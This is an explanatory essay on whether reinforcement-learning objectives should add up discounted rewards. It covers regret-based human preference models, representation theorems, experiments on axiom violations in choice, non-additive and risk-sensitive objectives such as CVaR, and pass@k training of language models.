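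Knox and co-authors proposed that people respond to regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. At the start, the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. After three good moves, the vehicle has lost 3 points and can still get 47, for a total of 44 and a regret of 0. After three bad moves, it has also lost 3 points but can get only 41, for a total of 38 and a regret of 6. Regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did. Rewards learned from the same choices also led to better driving when the researchers assumed that people responded to regret rather than to the sum.

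This result is not evidence against the sum as an objective. Regret is calculated from the highest total reward that the vehicle could achieve, so the people in the experiment may well have wanted it to maximise its summed reward, even though they didn't judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it. The finding also comes from one small game whose rules the participants had learned, and people may judge a conversation or a robot's movements differently.

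In a later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox and others asked what happens if people choose based on regret but the program assumes they compare sums of rewards. The numbers it learns then approximate how much worse each action is than the best one, rather than rewards, and a program can do well by picking the action with the highest number at each step. This may help to explain why the standard method has often worked despite its assumption. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes regret and learns a policy from people's choices without estimating rewards.

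In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the formula, rather than changing the formula to fit people. They showed people the relevant totals, trained them to use a particular rule, or reworded the question. People's choices moved towards whichever rule the researchers had picked, including the sum. A designer can therefore get answers that fit the formula, but those answers no longer show how people would have judged the clips on their own.

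## What can justify an assumption already in use

Economists and AI researchers were using the discounted sum long before most of the arguments for it appeared. Koopmans derived it from axioms 23 years after Samuelson's note, and the axioms for the reward hypothesis came decades after dynamic programming. Arguments like these are after-the-fact justifications, because people had already adopted the assumption for other reasons.

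Why people adopted an assumption is a separate question from whether it is justified. A surveyor may treat a field as flat because this makes the trigonometry easier, but the field may still be flat, and the surveyor can check. Likewise, the sum of rewards may be the right thing to maximise even though people chose it for convenience.

But because economists adopted the sum for convenience, its popularity is poor evidence that it is right. Suppose we initially give a formula a 20% chance of being right. If economists adopt only formulas that pass a test, and right ones pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 10%, then learning that they adopted this one raises its chance to 69% (0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08)). If they adopt whatever is easiest to solve, and right formulas are no easier to solve than wrong ones, the chance stays at 20%.

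Later arguments need a different kind of caution, because people who already use a formula have a motive to look for arguments in its favour. An argument's validity doesn't depend on who found it or when. But someone who has read five arguments for the sum and none against it can't conclude that no arguments against it exist, unless people searched equally hard for both.

### Successful predictions

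The best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions is Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, published in his book *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953). Critics had long complained that economics treats a person as "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". Friedman, an early supporter of expected utility, replied that the test of a theory is whether it correctly predicts what it is meant to predict. He claimed that important hypotheses have assumptions that are "wildly inaccurate descriptive representations of reality", because a good theory picks out the few facts that matter for prediction and ignores the rest. In one of his examples, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he solves the equations of motion, although he does not.

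On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody calculates a discounted sum before opening a savings account. (Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, argues that Friedman's essay mixes several inconsistent positions. This is the one people usually take from it.)

A false assumption can predict well until conditions change. Suppose a café sells coffee for £2, and a customer buys one every morning. One model assumes that coffee is worth £3 to the customer each day, whatever happened the day before. Another assumes that it is worth £5 after a day with coffee and £1 after a day without. As long as the café stays open, both models predict a purchase every morning. If it closes for a week, the first model predicts that the customer will buy coffee again when it reopens. The second predicts that the customer won't, provided they think only about that day's cup.

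Friedman could answer that a model that mispredicts the reopening has failed his test. That is fair, but it means we have to test predictions under the conditions in which we plan to use them. A government that wants to know how people will respond to a new pension rule can't rely only on how well a model fits their saving under the old rule.

The discounted sum also has a mixed record, since people in Thaler's survey discounted short delays far more steeply than long ones. A follower of Friedman could say that economists never meant to predict answers to survey questions. This may justify using the model for a country's total savings, but using it for one person's choices requires evidence about individuals.

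In *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, Musgrave (1981) argues that Friedman went wrong by failing to distinguish three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too small an effect to matter. A domain assumption states where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the early steps of developing a theory.

"Rewards add up over time" could be any of these, and each would need different support. As a negligibility assumption, it means yesterday's wine makes too little difference to today's to affect the choice. Suppose wine is worth 5 after a dry day, and a day without wine is worth 2. The assumption holds if yesterday's glass lowers the value of today's to 4.9, but not if it lowers that value to 1. As a domain assumption, it might restrict the formula to repair bills and other sums of money. As a heuristic assumption, it needs no evidence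 yet, but somebody has to replace it later.

Problems arise when people switch between the three without noticing. Samuelson's constant discount rate began as a heuristic assumption, but economists who used it to describe behaviour needed it to be true or close enough. After the experiments contradicted it, a defender could still say that the model applies only in a certain domain. This is a good reply if we can identify the domain in advance, as we can with repair bills. If the domain is "wherever people behave as the model predicts", the model can never be wrong and is no use for prediction.

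Philosophers of economics have since added the tractability assumption, which people make because they can't solve the problem without it. This describes Bellman's motive well, but we would still have to ask whether the error is negligible, or where the assumption holds.

### Conclusions that survive a change

We can also check whether a conclusion is robust, meaning that it still holds when we change an assumption. For example, suppose Sam chooses every weekend whether to party or relax. When Sam is sick, relaxing is better for every discount factor γ between about 0.45 and 1. Someone who can't decide whether γ should be 0.6 or 0.95 can still tell Sam to relax when sick. When Sam is healthy, partying is better only if γ is below about 0.97, so the advice for a healthy Sam depends on a value of γ that we would have to defend.

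To find these limits, let D be the difference in value between being healthy and being sick. Suppose Sam parties when healthy and relaxes when sick. Being healthy then brings 10 points more this weekend. It also brings a 70% chance of being healthy next weekend instead of 50%, so

D = 10 + 0.2γD, which gives D = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.2γ).

Relaxing gives a sick Sam 2 fewer points now and raises the chance of being healthy next weekend by 40 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if 0.4γD is more than 2, which is true when γ is above 0.45. Relaxing gives a healthy Sam 3 fewer points now and raises that chance by 25 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if 0.25γD is more than 3, which is true when γ is above 0.97.

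But all of these calculations add up rewards, so getting the same answer with many discount factors doesn't show whether adding is right. If Sam judged the whole series by its best weekend, a healthy Sam would party once, score 10, and have no reason to care about any later weekend, so relaxing when sick would be no better than partying.

The remedy is to vary the assumption that people dispute. Someone who doubts that rewards should be added won't be persuaded by a conclusion that holds across a range of discount factors, but might be by one that holds whether we use the sum, the worst step or the median. Even then, robustness supports the conclusion more than the assumption, because if we would give Sam the same advice under every reasonable rule, we don't need to know that adding is right.

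### What a representation theorem adds

*What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018) calls representation theorems "no more than equivalence results" and proposes several ways they could help economists who want only to predict behaviour.

Proving that a formula is equivalent to a set of axioms isn't evidence for the formula, but it can make the formula easier to judge. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The rule doesn't make 7,413 any more divisible by 3, but it is easier to see that 7 + 4 + 1 + 3 = 15 is divisible by 3 than to divide 7,413. Similarly, few people have an opinion about maximising r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂, but most can say whether last night's dinner affects what they want tonight, which the axioms rule out. The theorem can't make the formula more plausible than the axioms, so if people say that dinner does affect what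 they want, their answer counts against the formula too.

The theorem also shows only that the formula is one way to describe the preferences. Suppose three runs have rewards A = (3, 3, 3), B = (0, 0, 10) and C = (6, 0, 2), with totals of 9, 10 and 8. We could instead give each step a score of 2 to the power of its reward and multiply the scores. A then gets 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, B gets 1 × 1 × 1,024 = 1,024, and C gets 64 × 1 × 4 = 256. The two methods always give the same ranking, because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents. So we can't tell from someone's choices between fixed runs whether they are adding or multiplying.

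The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a similar point in 2000 about averaging over chance. Suppose that someone's confidence in an event with probability p is 9p + 1, a number from 1 to 10. To value a gamble, this person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by their confidence in it, adds up the results, and then subtracts the utility of each outcome. A fair coin flip for 20 or nothing is worth 5.5 × 20 + 5.5 × 0 − 20 = 90, and a certain 10 is worth 10 × 10 − 10 = 90. The two options tie, as they do under ordinary averaging, and the person always makes the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility. But their confidence in heads and in tails adds up to 11, more than the 10 they assign to something certain, which breaks the rules of probability. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise observes that nothing in the theorems indicates that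 probabilities constructed from preferences must match what a person believes.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that these theorems can't serve either of the foundational purposes philosophers have used them for. The first is to define what a person's beliefs and utilities are, and Zynda's example shows the difficulty with this. The second is to justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility.

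The job-seeker's utilities show the problem with the second use. The 0.7 for the contract only recorded which gambles the job-seeker would accept, so telling this person to "maximise your expected utility" means little more than "keep your preferences consistent with the axioms".

Many economists would accept this and say that utility was never meant to be anything else. This position is coherent and suits the reward hypothesis fairly well, because Sutton claims only that a suitable reward exists for every goal.

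### Axioms chosen to fit the formula

Another objection is that mathematicians choose axioms because they produce the formula they want. To some extent they have to, because characterising the discounted sum means adding conditions until no other formula satisfies them all. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed their additivity axiom for this reason.

This isn't a fault in itself, because the same would be true of axioms for a correct formula. But it means we should judge each axiom as if we had never seen the formula. The fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, temporal γ-indifference, is a good test case. In the earlier example, a person had to be indifferent between queuing before a holiday and queuing before a week of dull work, with a coin toss deciding which week they got. If γ for the queue is 0.9 instead of 1, the coin toss is replaced by a 1/(1 + γ) chance, or about 52.6%, of getting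 the week that comes after the queue.

The axiom fails the test when worded this way, because hardly anyone has an opinion about 52.6%, and nobody would think of the expression 1/(1 + γ) without the formula in mind.

But its content is easier to judge than its wording. The axiom requires that the odds that make the two gambles equally good for the holiday and the dull work also do so for every other pair, such as a concert and a trip to the dentist, but it doesn't dictate what those odds are. We could ask someone to find the balancing odds for one pair and then try them on another, without mentioning a sum or a discount factor.

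Many people would pass this test for a queue but would probably fail it for a large lunch. Suppose that a good dinner is normally better than a sandwich by 6 units, but only by 3 after a large lunch, while a concert is better than a film by 6 units either way. The lunch halves the difference for the meals, so γ would have to be 0.5 and the balancing odds two in three. For the concert and the film, γ would have to be 1 and the odds even, so no single γ works for both pairs.

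We can also describe this failure without balancing any odds. Before lunch, an even chance of the dinner or the film is as good as an even chance of the sandwich or the concert. After the large lunch, the second gamble is better. Lunch has changed the ranking of two gambles over what comes next, which memorylessness forbids. Someone who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can understand that condition and decide whether to accept it.

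The axiom also requires that γ never exceeds 1, so that no step can widen the difference between two futures. This limit is harder to defend without the formula in mind. Pitis's cliff walker has a factor of 1.2 on one path, yet the walker's preferences seem reasonable. The charge is therefore partly right, because someone who didn't know the theorem could accept memorylessness for many kinds of step but would have little reason to add the upper limit.

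### The argument from behaviour

Experiments on how people choose can also count against the standard objective. The argument runs as follows:

1. People's choices violate an axiom that the objective requires.
2. These violations are not mistakes.
3. The objective is meant to serve what these people value.
4. So the objective is wrong for that use.

There is plenty of evidence for the first premise, but that evidence can't establish the second, because people's mistakes don't refute a standard, as Kahneman argued in defending the sum. To test the second premise, we have to find out what people think of their own choices once they understand the conflict.

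Savage is the most famous person to have changed his mind. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais gave him the two choices between lottery tickets, and Savage preferred A in the first and D in the second. He later noticed that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options in each choice, so he considered only tickets 1 to 11. With only those tickets in play, he preferred the smaller prize for certain to ten chances in eleven of the larger one. He therefore kept A and changed D to C.

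*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) begins with Savage's comment on this change. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", and that preferences are subjective and so can't be wrong in the ordinary way, but can be wrong in a "more subtle sense".

Savage's revision shows that someone can violate independence by mistake, but it is weak evidence about anyone else because he had built his own theory on the axiom. His method of checking also assumes the disputed axiom, since ignoring tickets 12 to 100 means applying it. Allais thought those tickets mattered because they make A a certainty. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, finds a deeper disagreement behind the dispute. Allais treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute, while Savage worked with generalised characterisations, and the two sides found no common ground.

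### Asking people to think again

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. Those who violated the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read an argument for Allais's choices. When everyone chose again, few people changed their minds, and violations remained the most common pattern.

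The sample was tiny and the money imaginary, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that two larger experiments have since confirmed the result. In one, 147 people chose for real money. Before they read any arguments, 60 of them broke the axiom, and afterwards 61 did. The total barely changed because similar numbers switched in each direction. Of the 60 who read the argument for the axiom, 32 switched to obeying it, and of the 87 who read the argument for Allais's choices, 33 switched to breaking it.

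The kind of violation changed too. At first, people were about as likely to follow Allais's pattern, playing safe in the first choice and gambling in the second, as the opposite one. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. Reflection seems to have removed many violations that nobody has a reason for and added some that people could defend. But the arguments people read supported only Allais's pattern, so they may have just followed a suggestion. The same approach gave similar results for stationarity, the axiom behind constant discounting.

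Nielsen and Rehbeck instead showed six axioms, drawn with coloured circles, to 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. For each axiom, participants could choose a lottery themselves or have one chosen by applying the axiom, and either decision could determine how much they were paid. To catch people who would agree to anything, the researchers also included the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of independence, someone who prefers one lottery to another must reverse that preference when both are mixed with a third.

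This comes close to testing whether people would accept an axiom without knowing the theorem. Of the participants, 83% chose independence and 14% chose its opposite. They then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because earlier participants broke the axioms on them. Of those who had chosen independence, 75% broke it at least once. Across the six axioms, wanting to follow a rule did not make people noticeably more likely to follow it.

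Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had chosen and their own lottery choices. They could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Across all six axioms, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes, though they warn against generalising too far.

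The results for independence are much less clear. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested this axiom and its opposite with 500 people online:

| Rule and setting | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
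| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In an online study, some people chose the independence rule and others chose its opposite, that mixing two gambles with a third should reverse the order of preference between them. Both groups were equally willing to change their choices to fit the rule they had chosen. Yet hardly anyone can believe the opposite rule on reflection. So people who change their choices to fit a rule may only be confused or want to be consistent, and may not have recognised a mistake.

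People who reason carefully might be a better guide. The online participants also answered questions whose obvious answers are wrong, which tests how carefully they reason. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is only a correlation, but it isn't what we would expect if violations of independence were mistakes that careful thinkers correct.

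Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, partly because the original tests treated repeated choices by the same person as independent. They found only two axioms for which people were more willing to correct violations of the axiom than violations of its opposite. These were transitivity and the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is no longer available. They then tested the second axiom online with 451 new participants, who on average corrected 21% of their violations of it and 7% of their violations of its opposite.

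Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who break independence are rejecting it, but also that it may be too complicated for people to see that they have broken it. These explanations have opposite implications for the second premise, and the data fit either. The many conflicts that people left unresolved are just as hard to interpret, because some may come from tiredness. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost \$1, participants left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

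Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested axioms about time and chance together. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make imaginary investments for retirement, then pointed out inconsistencies and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices were closer to all but one of the axioms. This favours the view that violations are mistakes, at least for decisions that most students have never had to make.

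According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tried to establish whether violations are mistakes or intentional. For independence, the second premise seems true of some people and false of others. The premise is easier to assess for some axioms about time. A person who likes to alternate between Italian and Thai food would hardly consider this a mistake after hearing separability explained. Choosing the longer cold-water trial looks more like a mistake, since people rarely did so when they could compare the two records.

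### Forecasts, advice and machines

Suppose a pension company finds that many of its customers violate the independence axiom when they choose between a fixed income and a riskier investment.

If the company wants to forecast how many people will take the fixed income, it needs a model of what people do, including their mistakes. The second and third premises don't matter here. A violation counts against the standard objective if it is large enough to spoil the forecast. Otherwise, the company can ignore it.

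An adviser to one of these customers has to know whether the violation is a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who wants to obey independence may be better off with an investment they would not have chosen unaided. Like the experimenters, the adviser can show the customer the conflict and ask whether to give up the axiom or the chosen investments. Nielsen and Rehbeck quote the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who describes a choice between bringing the theory closer to reality and "preaching" it to people. An adviser may reasonably argue for the axiom for a while. If the customer understands the argument and still prefers the original investments, the axiom alone is no reason to overrule the customer.

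A program that invests for thousands of customers can't hold all those conversations. If it maximises expected utility, its choices will satisfy independence for every customer. Going by the laboratory figures, people would want that in about 34% of conflicts and would want the opposite in about 16%. We don't know what they would want in most of the rest. These figures come from students choosing between lotteries with prizes of at most \$30, so they aren't a sound basis for pension policy. But they do suggest that a designer who treats all violations as errors will sometimes override a considered preference, while treating none as errors will sometimes preserve a mistake.

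The same company might use another program to schedule repairs to its printers, with the aim of keeping the total bill low. The customers' attitudes to lotteries are irrelevant to that aim. Here the third premise is false, so the argument fails even if the first two are true. The drone designer who wants parcels shared between two villages doesn't need the argument, because the designer's own goal already breaks the axiom.

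A program that plans someone's dinners by adding up a fixed reward for each dish will serve the favourite every night if the dishes cost the same. Most people want variety and would still want it after hearing separability explained, and the program is supposed to please them. For them, a sum of rewards for separate dinners is the wrong objective, although a sum in which each reward also depends on the previous night's dinner might be good enough.

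## Replacing parts of the objective: gains and costs

A designer who rejects one assumption of the standard objective can usually keep the others. A program can combine rewards without adding them, put one goal strictly before another, or rank plans by their bad outcomes instead of their average. These changes capture goals that the sum of rewards misses, but they require more computation, weaken guarantees, or make choices less consistent over time.

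### Combining rewards without adding them

Bellman's equation needs an aggregation function that a program can compute one reward at a time, working back from the end of a run. Tang and colleagues show that many functions qualify if the program may store several numbers instead of one:

| Aggregation function | Stored numbers | Update for an earlier reward r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | s | r + γs | s |
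| Discounted maximum | m | larger of r and γm | m |
| Range | highest m, lowest n | larger of r and m, smaller of r and n | m − n |
| Mean | count n, total s | n + 1, s + r | s ÷ n |
| Variance | count n, total s, total of squares q | n + 1, s + r, q + r² | q/n − (s/n)² |

To compute the variance of the run (6, 0, 2), the program starts with the last reward and works backwards, storing the count, sum and sum of squares of the rewards so far. These go from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 2, 4), then (2, 2, 4), then (3, 8, 40), so the variance is 40/3 − (8/3)², or about 6.2. A fixed amount of storage, however large, isn't enough to compute the median exactly for runs of any length.

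Let T(s) be the stored numbers for a run that starts in state s and follows a given policy. If nothing depends on chance, Bellman's equation becomes

T(s) = update(r, T(s′))

where r is the reward now, s′ is the next state, and "update" is the rule in the third column. A program can evaluate any policy this way.

Finding the best policy is harder. Tang and colleagues give an equation that picks the best action in each state, but it assumes that one policy is best from every state. With the mean, there may be no such policy. For example, a run might begin with a reward of 0, after which the agent chooses between one last reward of 5 and three last rewards of 4. The single 5 has the higher mean from the moment of choice, but the three 4s are better once the 0 is counted, with a mean of 3 against 2.5.

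Successive approximation can also fail. If no reward exceeds 10 but the program's first guess for every state is 100, the undiscounted maximum never corrects it in an endless run, because the larger of 10 and 100 is 100. With γ = 0.9, the guess shrinks to 90, then 81, and so on. Tang and colleagues prove that the equation for a given policy has only one solution if the update shrinks differences between guesses in this way.

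Maximising the highest reward is harder when rewards are random. Suppose an agent wants the highest possible expected maximum and can choose between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 9 or nothing. Taken alone, the 5 is better than the gamble's average of 4.5. But if the agent has already received a 6, the 5 adds nothing, while the gamble raises the expected maximum to 7.5. The agent therefore has to remember its best reward so far. According to Tang and colleagues, an early method for this objective wrongly swapped the average and the maximum, and so maximised something else. They leave most of the theory for random environments to later work.

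The sum avoids this difficulty, but so does multiplying positive rewards, because past rewards then multiply every option by the same amount. The equation is just as simple:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) × E V(s′) ]

So the sum is not the only objective that is easy to optimise. The maximum and minimum are about as easy to handle in problems without chance, and the product is about as easy in problems with chance.

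In the experiments, changing the aggregation function changed what programs learned from the same rewards. In a simulated moon landing, maximising the discounted sum led to a smooth descent that used little fuel. Replacing the sum with the maximum led to violent thrusts and a higher risk of crashing, while using the minimum led to a cautious descent. When Tang and colleagues subtracted the variance from the sum, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, because successful landings and crashes both bring unusually large rewards or penalties, which increase the variance.

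They also trained a program to divide money among 11 sectors of the American stock market. Its objective was the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns. The program reached a ratio of 1.12 on later data, while two earlier methods that still maximised a sum but changed the rewards reached 0.48 and 0.29. These are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations between runs of 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22, so chance could explain the difference.

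### One goal strictly before another

The standard objective lets enough of one good thing make up for any amount of another. Some designers don't want safety to be traded off in this way. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* starts from a theorem Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If someone's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility except continuity, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of one. To compare two gambles, we compare the averages of the first utility, and compare the averages of the second only if those tie. This comparison is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary.

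The general theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds an axiom, Safety First, under which two numbers are enough. The axiom requires that any chance of a particular disaster, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble that carries no chance of it.

Let P be the probability that the rest of a run avoids the disaster, and let W be the expected discounted reward of the rest, counting runs that end in disaster as zero. Adding a safe step with reward r in front gives

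(P, W) → (P, P × r + γW)

where γ may depend on the step. The agent compares P first and W only to break ties.

A delivery robot might have one route that is 99% safe and earns 10, and another that is 98.9% safe and earns 1,000. Under the lexicographic rule it takes the first. A designer using a single reward could instead subtract a penalty c for an accident. The first route is then worth 9.9 − 0.01c on average and the second 989 − 0.011c, so the robot takes the first only if c is above 979,100. If the second route earned ten times as much, the penalty would have to be about ten times as large.

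If every multiplier is below 1, one fixed policy is still best from every starting state, as in the standard model. The more common method of constraints, where a designer sets a limit on risk and maximises reward within it, lacks this guarantee. If the limit is 1% and a fast route has a 2% risk, the best plan may be to toss a coin between that route and a slow one with no risk. Strictly, though, the theorem doesn't cover the safety formula above for endless runs, because P passes from step to step with a multiplier of exactly 1. A designer could make the theorem apply by discounting distant disasters slightly, but those disasters would then count for less.

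The larger drawback is that the second goal rarely affects the choice. A robot that estimates each route's safety from 10,000 trials has a typical error of about 0.1 percentage points on each, as large as the difference between the two routes, so it may give up a reward of 1,000 because of a random error. Some earlier algorithms allow a little slack on each goal, which brings back part of the trade-off that the designer wanted to forbid. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that goals nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice, and that lexicographic problems are still hard to solve.

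### Judging a plan by its worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the average of all outcomes with the average of the worst ones, which make up a fraction α of the total probability, chosen by the designer. At α = 100% it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst case. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, recommend it for studying how people and animals plan around dangers such as vehicle accidents and predators.

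Consider a choice between a certain 10 and an even chance of 30 or −5:

| Rule | Certain 10 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 12.5 | Gamble |
| Average of the worst 90% | 10 | 10.6 | Gamble |
| Average of the worst 80% | 10 | 8.1 | Certain 10 |
| Average of the worst 50% | 10 | −5 | Certain 10 |
| Average of −0.98^total | −0.817 | −0.826 | Certain 10 |

The worst 80% of outcomes include the whole 50% chance of −5 and 30 percentage points of the chance of 30, so their average is (0.5 × −5 + 0.3 × 30) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 8.1. The choice switches at α = 87.5%.

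The last row still takes an average, but first applies an exponential utility function to the total reward. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, explain that exponential functions are the only non-linear ones that let an agent ignore how much it has already earned. The agent can ignore past rewards because 0.98^(a+b) = 0.98^a × 0.98^b, so they multiply the utility of every option by the same amount.

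Exponential utility makes an agent cautious with little extra computation, but it can't represent someone who becomes less cautious as they grow richer, or a lunar rover that must reach its target before its energy runs out. For those goals, Koenig and colleagues add the total reward so far to the state. This total can take almost any value, so planning becomes slower.

### Plans that the agent abandons

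Bellman's method relies on an average of averages still being an average. *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) points out that CVaR does not have this property in general, so dynamic programming doesn't apply directly.

As a result, an agent that always uses the same α may make a plan and then drop it. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, α is 10%. The agent has a 90% chance of receiving 2 and a 10% chance of reaching state B. At B it can stop with 0, or gamble on a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2.

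| Plan | Possible outcomes at the start | CVaR at the start | CVaR on reaching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at B | 0 (10%), 2 (90%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble at B | −2 (1%), 1 (9%), 2 (90%) | 0.7 | −2 |

At the start the agent plans to gamble, because the worst tenth of the outcomes then consists mostly of 1s. If it reaches B, it considers only the worst tenth of what can happen from there, which is the −2, and it stops, even though the plan already allowed for reaching B. Economists worry about the same kind of conflict between a plan and a later choice when someone is impatient only about the present, but this agent doesn't discount at all.

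Other measures of risk can produce stranger behaviour. In an example from *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015), a planner limits the variance of its total cost. If it is lucky and incurs no cost in the first stage, its plan requires it to seek losses later, because a low total would increase the variance.

One remedy is for the agent to keep judging outcomes as it did at the start. Everything that can happen at B belongs to the worst tenth of the original outcomes, so on reaching B the agent should raise α from 10% to 100%. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) mentions a general decomposition of CVaR in which the risk level changes in this way as events unfold. The agent has to include this level in its state, and a very cautious agent may have to become risk-neutral just after bad luck.

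A second remedy is to nest the measure. The agent applies CVaR to the last step, then to the resulting values at the step before, and so on. It never abandons a plan, and it can work backwards as in Bellman's method, but each step makes it more cautious. Suppose it loses 5 only if three independent 10% chances all come up, a risk of one in a thousand. At each stage the bad branch makes up the whole worst tenth of outcomes, so the nested value is −5, as if the loss were certain. Gagne and Dayan give a similar case in which the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a remote chance of losing 5.

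The choice between a certain 10 and an even chance of 30 or −5 shows the same problem over time. With nested CVaR at 50%, an agent offered this choice in 100 independent rounds takes the 10 every time, for a total of 1,000. If it gambled every time, even the worst half of the possible totals would average about 1,111.

One can also choose a policy first and then find a risk measure to suit it. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes a given policy that no other policy uniformly improves on and constructs nested risk measures under which an agent would never want to depart from it. This may help an agent stick to a good policy, but it gives no independent reason to think the policy is good.

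### When the reward comes at the end of an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training on mathematics or programming, a checker often gives the finished answer a single reward R, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The rewards are then 0, 0, …, 0, R, and their undiscounted sum is R. *RSPO* (2025) writes the usual objective as E R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the whole answer.

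Summing rewards makes little difference when a model receives a single reward R at the end and zero before that. The sum is R, the last reward is R, and the highest reward is also R if R is not negative. A developer who trains a model this way doesn't have to believe that value adds up over time.

Averaging still matters, because the same prompt can lead to different answers. With one try per problem, a model that always solves half of a set of problems and never the other half solves 50%. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time solves 30%. With ten independent tries per problem, the first model still solves 50%, while the second solves 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, at least once.

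Which model is better depends on how people will use it. If a programmer can run automatic tests on ten versions of some code and keep one that passes, the second model is far better. If nobody can tell which of the ten answers is right and someone picks one at random, the second model's success rate is still 30%.

### Training for the best of several tries

If p is the chance of solving a problem in one try, the chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) trains models to maximise it directly. The model writes n answers to each problem, and each correct answer gets a reward of k/n. A wrong answer gets k/n multiplied by the probability that k − 1 answers picked at random from the others include a correct one.

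With four answers and k = 2, a single correct answer gets 0.5 and the three wrong ones get about 0.17 each. If three answers are correct, all four get 0.5. Training then doesn't discourage the wrong one, because any pair that contains it also contains a correct answer.

Walder and Karkhanis tested the method on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with two fairly small models:

| Model | Trained for | Solved in one try | Solved in 16 tries |
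|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | One try | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | Best of 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | One try | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Best of 8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |

Training for the best of eight tries raised the success rate with 16 tries by 5 or 6 percentage points, but lowered the single-try rate by 2 or 3. Walder and Karkhanis also report that both rates can improve if training gradually changes k, the number of tries from which the best is taken.

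*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss on a single try to conflicts between problems. There is no such conflict within one problem, because anything that raises p also raises 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small increase in p raises the chance of success in k tries by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 10, the multiplier is about 3.9 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.02 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds a similar shift, from problems of medium difficulty to harder ones.

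All the problems share one set of model parameters, so a change that helps with hard problems may hurt on easy ones. For example, suppose the model's chance of success in one try, p, is 0.10 on half the problems and 0.90 on the other half. If training changes these to 0.15 and 0.80, the average chance of success in one try falls from 50% to 47.5%. The average chance of at least one success in ten tries rises from about 83% to 90%, because the model does better on the hard problems and is still almost certain to solve the easy ones at least once.

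Barakat and colleagues argue that success on the first try matters even when retries are possible, because extra answers take time and money and some prompts have no reliable checker. The best of eight answers is therefore the wrong training objective for a developer who wants one dependable answer.

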